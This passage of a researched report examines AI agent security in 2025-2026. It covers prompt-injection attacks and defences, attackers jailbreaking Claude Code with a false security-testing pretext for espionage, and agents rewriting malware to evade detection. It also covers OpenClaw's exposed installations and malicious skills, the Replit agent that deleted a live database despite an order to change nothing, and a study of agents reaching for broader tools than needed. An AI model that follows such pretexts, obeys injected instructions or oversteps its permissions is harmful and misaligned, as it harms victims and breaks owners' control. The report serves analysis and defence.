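An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, got a similar result for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. None of the firm's 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that the problem had gone away. He doubted that auto mode could catch an attack in which the instructions for running a program's tests included downloading an innocent-looking but malicious package. Programmers routinely download unfamiliar packages, so the attack would look like normal work.

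Independent papers tend to study weaker systems. For *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent on a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and asked it to summarise web pages with instructions hidden in their descriptions. The agent leaked private data in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on its final answer missed 95% of the leaks, because the answer looked fine. The researchers had placed the secret directly in the model's input with hardly any protection, so 89% is roughly the leak rate when nobody tries to prevent the attack. Restricting which websites the agent could contact worked considerably better than defences in the wording of the prompt, which helped only a little.

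Buyers can't easily compare companies. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of task and showed the effect of repeated attempts, while OpenAI published a single score for one kind of task and Google published no scores for its Gemini 3 models. This difference in disclosure is partly why Anthropic's numbers get the most scrutiny.

### Whether careful design is enough

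The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is sceptical of how governments are adopting AI, thinks the flaw should rule agents out of sensitive work altogether. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, tested agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI on a job that companies advertise, checking other people's software for security problems. They planted instructions in the software, and the agent read them and ran the attacker's commands on the user's computer.

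AI Now concludes that developers cannot fix this in the model, because models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, and against any agent that reads untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It says that limiting an agent's autonomy may reduce the risk, but that organisations will struggle to remove the risk entirely.

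David C accepts nearly all of this diagnosis but draws a milder conclusion. He argues that if nobody can make the model reliable, the designer should assume that an attacker will sometimes control it, and should limit what it can do when that happens. He prefers safeguards in ordinary software, which apply the same rule every time, to another model that an attacker might also fool. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let that stranger do.

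Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice agent from making payments at all, since no firm lets strangers make payments from its account. But the firm could have ordinary software check each payment and allow it only if the account belongs to a listed supplier and the sum matches an existing order. A forged invoice could still fool the model, but at worst a real supplier would be paid early. At a success rate of 0.2%, five hundred forged invoices would fool the model once on average. That is perhaps too often if one success could empty the account, but the firm could tolerate it if the only consequence were an early payment.

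In exchange, a person has to approve every new supplier and every change of bank details, which are the tedious jobs the owner hoped to hand over. Such restrictions are less of a problem the more predictable the task is. They most limit an assistant that is supposed to handle anything, which is the kind companies most like to advertise.

Asking the user to approve each step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command that appeared among routine requests for permission. Anthropic reported that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, but AI Now, which has no such interest, also warns that tired or hurried people will approve whatever appears on the screen. Anthropic proposes letting software do more of the checking, while AI Now proposes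 keeping agents out of places where a mistake would be serious.

AI Now has the stronger argument about agents that must read strangers' text, run whatever code they like and reach vital systems. Even at the low rates in the tests above, some attempts succeed, and a power station's operators have to plan for them. Its case is weaker for narrower jobs such as paying invoices, because a check outside the model can still work when the model fails. AI Now's own advice against agents depends on what they can read and reach, so it also treats design as relevant.

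However, somebody has to build those checks and switch them on. A developer can do this for a finished product, but it is much harder for users who connect their own mailbox, browser and add-ons, because tools that are safe individually may together supply all three parts of the trifecta. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that Lockdown Mode was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality. As Willison observed, the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings do not provide robust protection against a determined thief.

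## The Claude Code espionage campaign, 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that spies had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other people's computers. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacker was the user, unlike in EchoLeak, which turned an assistant against its user. OpenAI had feared that users would misuse GPT-2, but Claude Code could also use tools.

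Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company believes the campaign was the first documented cyberattack to run largely without human intervention at scale. Many security researchers doubted that description, and a few doubted the whole report.

### How the attackers used the agent

The attackers first built a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The program let Claude use a web browser and common hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. As is usual in misuse, the attackers set Claude's permissions themselves.

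Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers jailbroke it by claiming to work for a security company that was testing defences. Real testers make similar requests, and each job looked harmless by itself. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September because its activity was so persistent, and spent ten days banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

An intrusion went roughly like this:

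1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude surveyed the target's systems and reported what it had found.
3. Claude looked for a weakness and prepared a way to exploit it. A person reviewed the plan and approved the attack.
4. Claude collected passwords inside the network and worked out what they opened. A person authorised their use on sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. A person decided what to take.
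6. Claude wrote up the operation so that somebody else could continue it.

In a shorter post accompanying the report, Anthropic estimated that each campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for people. These decisions were quick. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In a database theft, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

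Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly thirty targets but did not name the victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstates the number, opening with a breach of at least 30 organisations, while heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* understates it, reporting that the attack was ultimately prevented.

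### What "80 to 90%" counts

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it never said what it was counting. In the two timed examples, the model's share of the hours was between 86% and 99%. Its share of the requests would be close to 100%, because a person can't type several a second. Its share of the decisions to attack and to steal would be less than half, because people made most of them.

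The figure also leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. Suppose the framework took 500 hours to build, and each target then takes 10 hours of work, 9 of them by Claude. Claude does 90% of the work on each target, but if we include the building time, its share of the total is 34% after 30 targets (270 of 800 hours) and 86% after 1,000 (9,000 of 10,500), so the framework saves its owners very little work unless they reuse it.

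Anthropic originally reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected its post a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the lower rate shows that software was sending the requests. It doesn't show how much judgement the model supplied, since an ordinary network scanner works faster than that.

Some critics also misread the percentage, which was Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everybody else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. A model can do 90% of the work while getting much of it wrong, which fits a campaign in which most targets apparently weren't breached.

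### A sole witness with something to sell

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none, so defenders couldn't tell whether they had been victims, as Toby Murray points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Anthropic's report didn't name the hacking tools either.

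Anthropic's report could have offered more detail. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for a group with suspected links to China that it believed was using language models. Volexity based this belief partly on the "nonsensical decisions" in the attacks, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators privately to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. This may have protected those organisations, but it didn't help other readers check the story. He also gave CyberScoop reasons for blaming China. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese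 holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked how often people had intervened and which tasks standard tools could have done equally well. Others questioned Anthropic's motive. The security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published such models, so he had an interest too. The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had boasted of a model's skill at finding complex flaws. He backed down after the model appeared, on inspection, to have invented both a flaw and its repair.

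The suspicion that this is marketing is reasonable, because a story about spies choosing Claude advertises how capable it is. But the story also describes safeguards that failed against a simple lie and passwords that Claude invented, which make poor advertising. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and the affected organisations. Any of them could have contradicted its account, so the whole campaign is unlikely to be fiction. They could not have checked the percentage, because only Anthropic and the attackers could see what Claude had done.

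It was unclear why Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better or more convenient than the alternatives. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* (2026) concludes that this was probably why people linked to the Chinese military later used Claude for weapons work.

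### New abilities, or old ones at a lower price

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use, so Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, objected that they were not "inventing something new". Ars Technica reports that many researchers compare such uses of AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has existed for decades without making attacks much more severe. Lawfare replies that the use of open-source tools is to be expected, and that the attackers' framework let one person do far more hacking.

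Both sides can be right, because how much risk an agent adds depends on who the attacker is. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) notes that state hackers have long had the advantage even without AI. Klein estimated that the operation would have needed about ten people without the agent. A state like China can easily find ten hackers, so the agent mainly saved it labour. An attacker working alone usually can't, so the same saving may determine whether the operation happens.

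However, Klein's estimate of a ten-person team adds little support to the 80 to 90% figure, because that figure already implies roughly the same thing. If people still do 10 to 20% of the work, one person can finish five to ten jobs in the time that one job used to take.

Saving labor matters even if every step of the attack is already known. Suppose a criminal needs 40 hours to attack a small firm by hand, values his time at $50 an hour, and has a 5% chance of making $20,000.

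| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal's time per firm | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Cost per firm, including computing | $2,000 | $300 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 2.5% |
| Average takings per firm | $1,000 | $500 |
| Average profit per firm | −$1,000 | $200 |
| Firms attacked in 2,000 hours | 50 | 500 |
| Average number of break-ins | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Attacking the firm by hand is unprofitable. The agent is half as good at breaking in, but it makes the attack profitable and produces five times as many victims. An attacker can tolerate a low success rate if attempts are cheap enough, which is one answer to Ars Technica's question about what good the automation was when so few of GTG-1002's attacks succeeded. The example assumes, though, that the criminal can sell the data or collect the ransom as easily for twelve firms as for two, and an agent may not help much with that.

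Speed also matters because defenders need time to react. If a firm's security staff read overnight alarms at nine in the morning, an intruder who breaks in at midnight and needs only three hours will have left before they arrive, while one who needs twelve will still be at work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which criminals went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

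### Attacks with agents in 2026

Before GTG-1002, most public reports described models as assistants to hackers. The Stack cites an October 2025 OpenAI report that attackers had used the company's models to write basic malware, and Axios cites a Google finding that Russian military hackers had used AI to write malicious scripts against Ukrainian targets. Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 says that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One reason is that anybody can now download a ready-made framework, so attackers can skip the part that Klein called the hardest.

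Reports of such operations often give the number of targets first, though many of the attacks failed. The first four rows below come from Anthropic, and the last comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

| Operation | Targets | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations | Email stolen from at least 8 |
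| Group in Hunan, China | About 50 organisations | 3 described |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations | At least 14 |
| Lone operator in Zhuhai, China | More than 460 targets | Data taken from 3 organisations and commands run on 11 systems, all by hand |

The hacktivist's success rate of one in three shouldn't be taken as typical, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic gave no overall figures for misuse, though it did publish indicators of compromise this time.

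The Russian group stole email from diplomats and officials, design software from a drone company and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security products detected its malware, agents rewrote the code until the products no longer detected it. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The hacktivist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a dark web site where visitors could look people up by name.

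One case was a prompt injection attack that, unlike EchoLeak, had a victim. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed the company's access keys for several AI providers. He went on to run further attacks at the company's expense, including attempts on about thirty AI companies in four days. He wanted an unreleased Claude model, but according to Anthropic he never got it.

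The Russian group had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Martin reports that Microsoft's own investigation linked this activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This helps confirm the intrusions and who was behind them, but still only Anthropic can see how much of the work Claude did.

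Anthropic claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its own cases only partly support this. Two members of the Hunan group were undergraduates, and the group found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. But one of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, which firms could already defend against before AI agents existed.

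Reuters stresses in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that people often supervised the operations rather than carrying them out themselves. Anthropic adds that how autonomous an attack is and how much harm it does are separate questions, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

The Zhuhai operator illustrates this, and the evidence about him comes from Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, not the company that made his model. He ran an agent based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and in May 2026 it accidentally put his working files on the open internet. Unit 42 read the logs and found no further instructions from him after the first task. The agent tried one product, decided that too few installations were vulnerable, and looked for a more popular one. It then probed about 40 of the roughly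 25,000 exposed installations in China and found three with outdated software. It broke into none of them, because the attack needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. The operator carried out all of the confirmed break-ins manually.

The comparison isn't fair, because he attacked different products by hand. He had also deleted a list of further targets, so there may be more victims. Still, the agent was good at choosing targets, which Unit 42 says would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. An ordinary login requirement stopped it. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed only narrowly and that the trend matters more than this outcome. That forecast comes from a firm that sells security products, and the logs alone aren't enough to establish it.

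In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries also warned that leading models would transform cyber attack and defence within months. The agencies have no product to sell, but a forecast isn't evidence of a break-in. In November 2025 Axios reported that experts had been expecting fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months, and suggested that GTG-1002 had shortened that timeline. Ten months later, Anthropic described operations that ran for hours or days with little supervision, although people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from the stolen data.

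## OpenClaw, 2026: an agent with access to its users' computers

A few months after the spies gave Claude Code hacking tools, tens of thousands of people gave another agent, OpenClaw, access to their computers. OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. He called it Clawdbot until Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude, then Moltbot for three days, and OpenClaw from 30 January 2026.

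Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported in late January that over 85,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, within about a week. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars. A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure interest rather than use. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes fans who called the software "AI with hands".

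A user installs OpenClaw on a laptop or a rented server, connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and gives it orders through WhatsApp or another chat service. It can browse the web, read and write files, send emails, manage a calendar and shop, and it can work unattended. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it usually has the same privileges on the computer as its user, and that its main session runs outside any sandbox by default.

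Some of the warnings came from the project itself. Steinberger wrote that "most non-techies should not install this", according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security company Bitsight. Steinberger was giving away a hobby project, so his warning was probably not a sales pitch.

### How many installations strangers could reach

Owners control OpenClaw through a web page, and anyone who gets into that page can give the agent orders. Many owners put the page on the public internet so they could reach it from anywhere.

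Several people counted these pages in early 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* and Cruz's count all come from companies that scan the internet. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up a figure during a VentureBeat interview, which Claw Times reposted. CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) also used Censys data.

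| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Searched for the control page's title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Scanned the internet daily and added up distinct installations | Over 30,000 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Looked for the page's title, icon and other signs | 42,900 addresses |
| Late March | Maor | Ran a live Censys search | Nearly 500,000 |
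| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Used Censys probes that identified the software | 63,070 |

The last two figures differ by a factor of eight, although both come from Censys data. The lower one is safer to rely on because it includes only machines that answered a probe that day. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats the half-million figure. CyberDesserts also writes that exposure had fallen sharply since February, but its own total is higher than every February count in the table. Showing a fall would require two counts made in the same way.

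Censys found that most of the reachable pages still required an access key, but this protection was sometimes weak. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a password, and versions from before the last name change could run without one. Some owners also installed a relay program that made every visitor appear to be connecting from the owner's own computer, which could let strangers in without a login. The totals don't separate poorly protected installations from well-protected ones.

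SecurityScorecard blames the default settings, which it says accept connections from the whole internet. Censys says that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and Cruz describes an installer that asks the user to choose. By their accounts, many owners exposed OpenClaw to the internet themselves, often after seeing an insecure-connection error.

SecurityScorecard also judged that attackers could run their own commands on 15,200 of the machines. The project had fixed the three published flaws on 29 January, but many owners had not updated. Attackers can exploit the best known of the three only if the owner clicks a malicious link, but they can do so even if the control page is not on the internet, so the number of exposed pages is a poor way to estimate how many people that flaw put at risk.

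The figures for earlier breaches are weaker still. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that SecurityScorecard had linked 549 installations to previous breaches, and took this to mean that attackers had already compromised some of them. SecurityScorecard's article gives 53,300, which is more than the total number of addresses it reports. The article explains that a link means the organisation hosting the machine appears in older breach records. Many owners rented servers from large cloud companies, so such a record is weak evidence about the agent on a particular server.

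There is better evidence that attackers were looking for victims. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy installation and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the language model and attacked the control software. A decoy can't show how many victims they found.

### Malicious skills and stored passwords

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular job. They share these skills on a site called ClawHub. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there.

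Fortune (2026) reports that the group OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills uploaded within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the computers of people who installed them. This is stronger evidence than the counts of exposed pages because somebody had built and published working attacks, though 14 is the number of skills, not the number of victims.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger figure, from a survey in which 26.1% of agent skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerable skill has a flaw that an attacker might use, but its author may be honest, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of skills are malicious.

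Xie and colleagues also found that checking each skill separately isn't enough. In a sandbox, they paired skills that found things, such as files, with skills that acted on them. Each skill did almost no harm by itself, but the pairs led to harmful results in up to 33.6% of trials. In another test, the agent approved 27.0% of risky requests after reading one skill's audit notes, compared with 15.7% without them, although the notes authorised nothing.

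OpenClaw also needs the keys to its owner's accounts. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that OpenClaw often stores sensitive data, including these keys, in unencrypted files. Adversa AI points out that common password-stealing programs can collect them. Both sources describe how the software works, but neither reports how many thefts have occurred. The Register found that version 2.0, released on 30 August, still didn't encrypt its store of passwords and keys.

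*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, so the total partly reflects how hard people were looking. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied problems reported by users and developers. They started with over 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues, kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described real security concerns, and identified 521 weaknesses of 59 types. The most common were problems with access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. The researchers say they did not check whether the weaknesses could be exploited.

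### Moltbook and the talking agents

Most of the public excitement was about Moltbook, a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Some posts described a new religion and plans for a revolt, and one proposed a language that only agents could read. *Agents Unleashed* reproduces a post titled "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity, a supposed point at which machines advance beyond human control.

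Such posts were weak evidence of what agents wanted or would do. At first, the site could not check whether an agent had written a post, and the Wired journalist Reece Rogers posted there himself by copying the commands that agents used. Real agents also wrote what their owners asked them to. The Mac Observer reported that people had directly produced most of the viral screenshots, and The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote.

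Even a post that no person had prompted would prove little. Language models learn from a great deal of science fiction and many online forums, so a model posting on a forum for robots is likely to write about a robot revolt. Willison said the agents were acting out such stories.

The number of participants was misleading too. The security company Wiz found that 17,000 people had registered the site's 1.5 million agents, about 88 each. Tenable, another security company, tried to get agents on the site to reveal information about their computers and run a command, with minimal success. It saw no easy way to tell agents from spam bots or from people pretending to be agents.

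Wiz had got its numbers through a serious security hole. Moltbook's database was open to anyone who found a key in the site's public code, and it contained 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. A stranger could have taken over any agent's account on the site. Schlicht said he hadn't written a line of the code and had directed an AI to write it. He closed the hole within hours of hearing from Wiz.

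George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that the conversations were "mostly performative" and partly faked, but he considered the site a live demonstration of what security researchers had warned about. The leaked tokens were a good reason to worry about agents, unlike the talk of revolt, which attracted more attention.

### A deleted database

An agent with broad permissions can also do damage without an attacker. The best-known example predates OpenClaw. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

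Lemkin published his exchanges with the agent, in which it wrote that it had panicked and that he couldn't get the data back. He then restored the data with Replit's tools. The agent's claim to have panicked is not good evidence of why it deleted the database, because a model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, apologised, and announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one.

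Masad's remedy was better than a firmer instruction would have been. "Change nothing" was text in the conversation, which made the agent less likely to delete anything but could not stop it. The database accepted the command because the agent's account had permission to give it. The same mistaken command would have had very different results with other permissions:

| What the agent's account may do | What the command destroys |
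|---|---|
| Read the live database | Nothing |
| Change a separate copy | The copy |
| Change the live database but not its backups | Changes since the last backup |
| Change the live database and its backups | Everything |

The permissions set the worst possible damage, and the agent's reliability determines how often the damage happens. On average,

expected loss = chance of the mistake × damage it can do

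Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of deleting the database it works on, and losing the live database would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $500 a week. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes would reduce that to $50. Giving the original model only a copy of the database, which would cost $1,000 to rebuild, would reduce it to $1. The copy is the better choice here, as long as the agent can still do its job with it.

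In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, told reporters about a less dramatic accident. His OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on a dating site and begun screening matches. To see what the agent could do, he had connected it to sites for agents, but he hadn't asked it to find him a date, and nothing limited it to doing what he wanted.

### Do agents use more power than they need?

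Broad permissions would matter less if agents always chose the tool with the narrowest permissions that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether eleven language models do this. Each of its 544 scenarios includes six tools that can all complete the task, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar could use a tool that reads only the calendar, or one that also opens the user's emails and files.

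The researchers counted it as a failure if the agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one it hadn't tried. They also made narrow tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models failed most often, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed in less than 10%. The errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in 35 more after trying two.

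This test is strict, because a sensible employee might also ask for administrator access after two ordinary methods had failed, even with a third still available. The tools were simulated, and developers have since replaced some of the models. But real connections often fail, and an agent that responds by seeking administrator access will eventually use it when nobody is watching.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop models from using more powerful tools than they need. Yang and colleagues successfully trained two models to refuse harmful requests, but the rate of unnecessarily powerful tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped less once tools began to fail. Training aimed at this habit worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% of scenarios. Owners can avoid the problem completely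 by not connecting the broad tool.

### Old faults under a new name

Many security people saw nothing new in this. SecurityScorecard wrote that agents inherit and amplify old classes of vulnerability rather than create new ones. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* found no categories of risk in OpenClaw beyond those of agents in general. Rapid7, a security company that studied which AI services people expose to the internet, concluded that existing controls still work but need to be adapted for AI.

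They have a good case. Control pages exposed to the internet, one-letter passwords, missed updates and unencrypted keys have caused security problems for decades, and the remedies are well known. The more skilled visitors to the decoy ignored the model. Companies keep live databases separate from experiments because human programmers also delete things by mistake.

Akhond and colleagues' results support this view less than they seem to. All 521 weaknesses fit a standard catalogue of software flaws, but the researchers had set out to sort them into it. They also found failures that the catalogue describes poorly, in which an ordinary flaw becomes dangerous because a model reads something and then acts on it. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes a demonstration in which Matvey Kukuy emailed an OpenClaw installation a message with hidden instructions, and the agent acted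 on them immediately. EchoLeak involved the same weakness in Copilot, but Copilot could not run programs on its user's computer.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* gives the main reply to the sceptics. It separates bugs that programmers can fix, such as the flaw that needed a click, from a weakness it calls "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user". Programmers cannot remove that power without removing the reason people installed the agent. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard partly agrees, saying in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that the ability to act across many services is both the appeal and the risk.

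Strong passwords, updates, encrypted keys and a shop that checks its skills don't make the assistant less useful. They would have dealt with most of the problems counted in February's alarming figures, so the sceptics are right about those problems. The reply to the sceptics does hold for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can also send messages and run programs. The traditional advice is to give each program only the privileges its job requires, but the owner of a general assistant can't say in advance what the job is.

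An agent can add to security risks even when its faults are of a familiar kind. Few of OpenClaw's users would have opened their email and files to remote access over the internet without an agent to make it worthwhile. Censys saw the number of exposed installations rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and most of the people running them had not had these faults the month before.

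In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies and banks, which is close to what AI Now recommends for sensitive work. Private users mostly have to set their own limits. Version 2.0 made the software easier to install, but according to The Register it still left the sandbox off by default.

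## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a model withheld for its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new language model so good at hacking that the company did not plan to sell it to the public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar tool. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the initial group numbered roughly 50 and that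 about 150 more were added in June.

Outsiders have since been able to check many of Anthropic's claims, as they could not with OpenAI's fears about GPT-2.

### How the model searched for flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a fairly simple procedure.

1. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code into a container, a closed environment with no internet connection.
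2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Many copies of the agent each take a different file, starting with the highest rated. Their instruction amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
4. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and either reports a flaw with a demonstration attack or reports that it found nothing.
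5. Another copy reads the reports and discards flaws that are real but trivial.
6. Hired experts check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the people who maintain the software.

The agent had a lot of autonomy but almost no permissions, since it could reach nothing outside the container.

One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When an OpenBSD machine sends data, it keeps a list of the stretches that the other computer has not yet confirmed receiving. If one message both removed the only entry on this list and added a new one, the machine would write to an entry that no longer existed and crash. To do that, the message had to contain a position both before the missing stretch and after the last confirmed byte.

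No valid position can meet both conditions. But OpenBSD stores positions as 32-bit numbers, which return to zero after about 4.3 billion. Its method of comparing two positions gives the wrong answer when they are about 2^31 (2.1 billion) apart. OpenBSD also didn't check where the confirmed stretch began, so an attacker could name a position about 2.1 billion away, meet both conditions, and crash the machine remotely.

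The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew which run would succeed. Anthropic's full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. A moderately successful criminal could afford even the full search.

The report's main claims were:

- The model had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.
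- It had produced working exploits for Firefox 181 times. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed it twice in several hundred attempts.
- Experts had reviewed 198 of its reports, and in 89% of them they agreed exactly with the model about how severe the flaw was.
- Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

Maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could describe only a few without helping attackers. For some of the others it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. It is practically impossible to work out the document from the hash, but if Anthropic later publishes a document with the same hash, readers will know that it had that document in April. As Carlini and colleagues admit, a hash doesn't prove anything about the contents of the document, which could be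 empty, so readers in April had to take most of the claims on trust.

### How many reports were wrong

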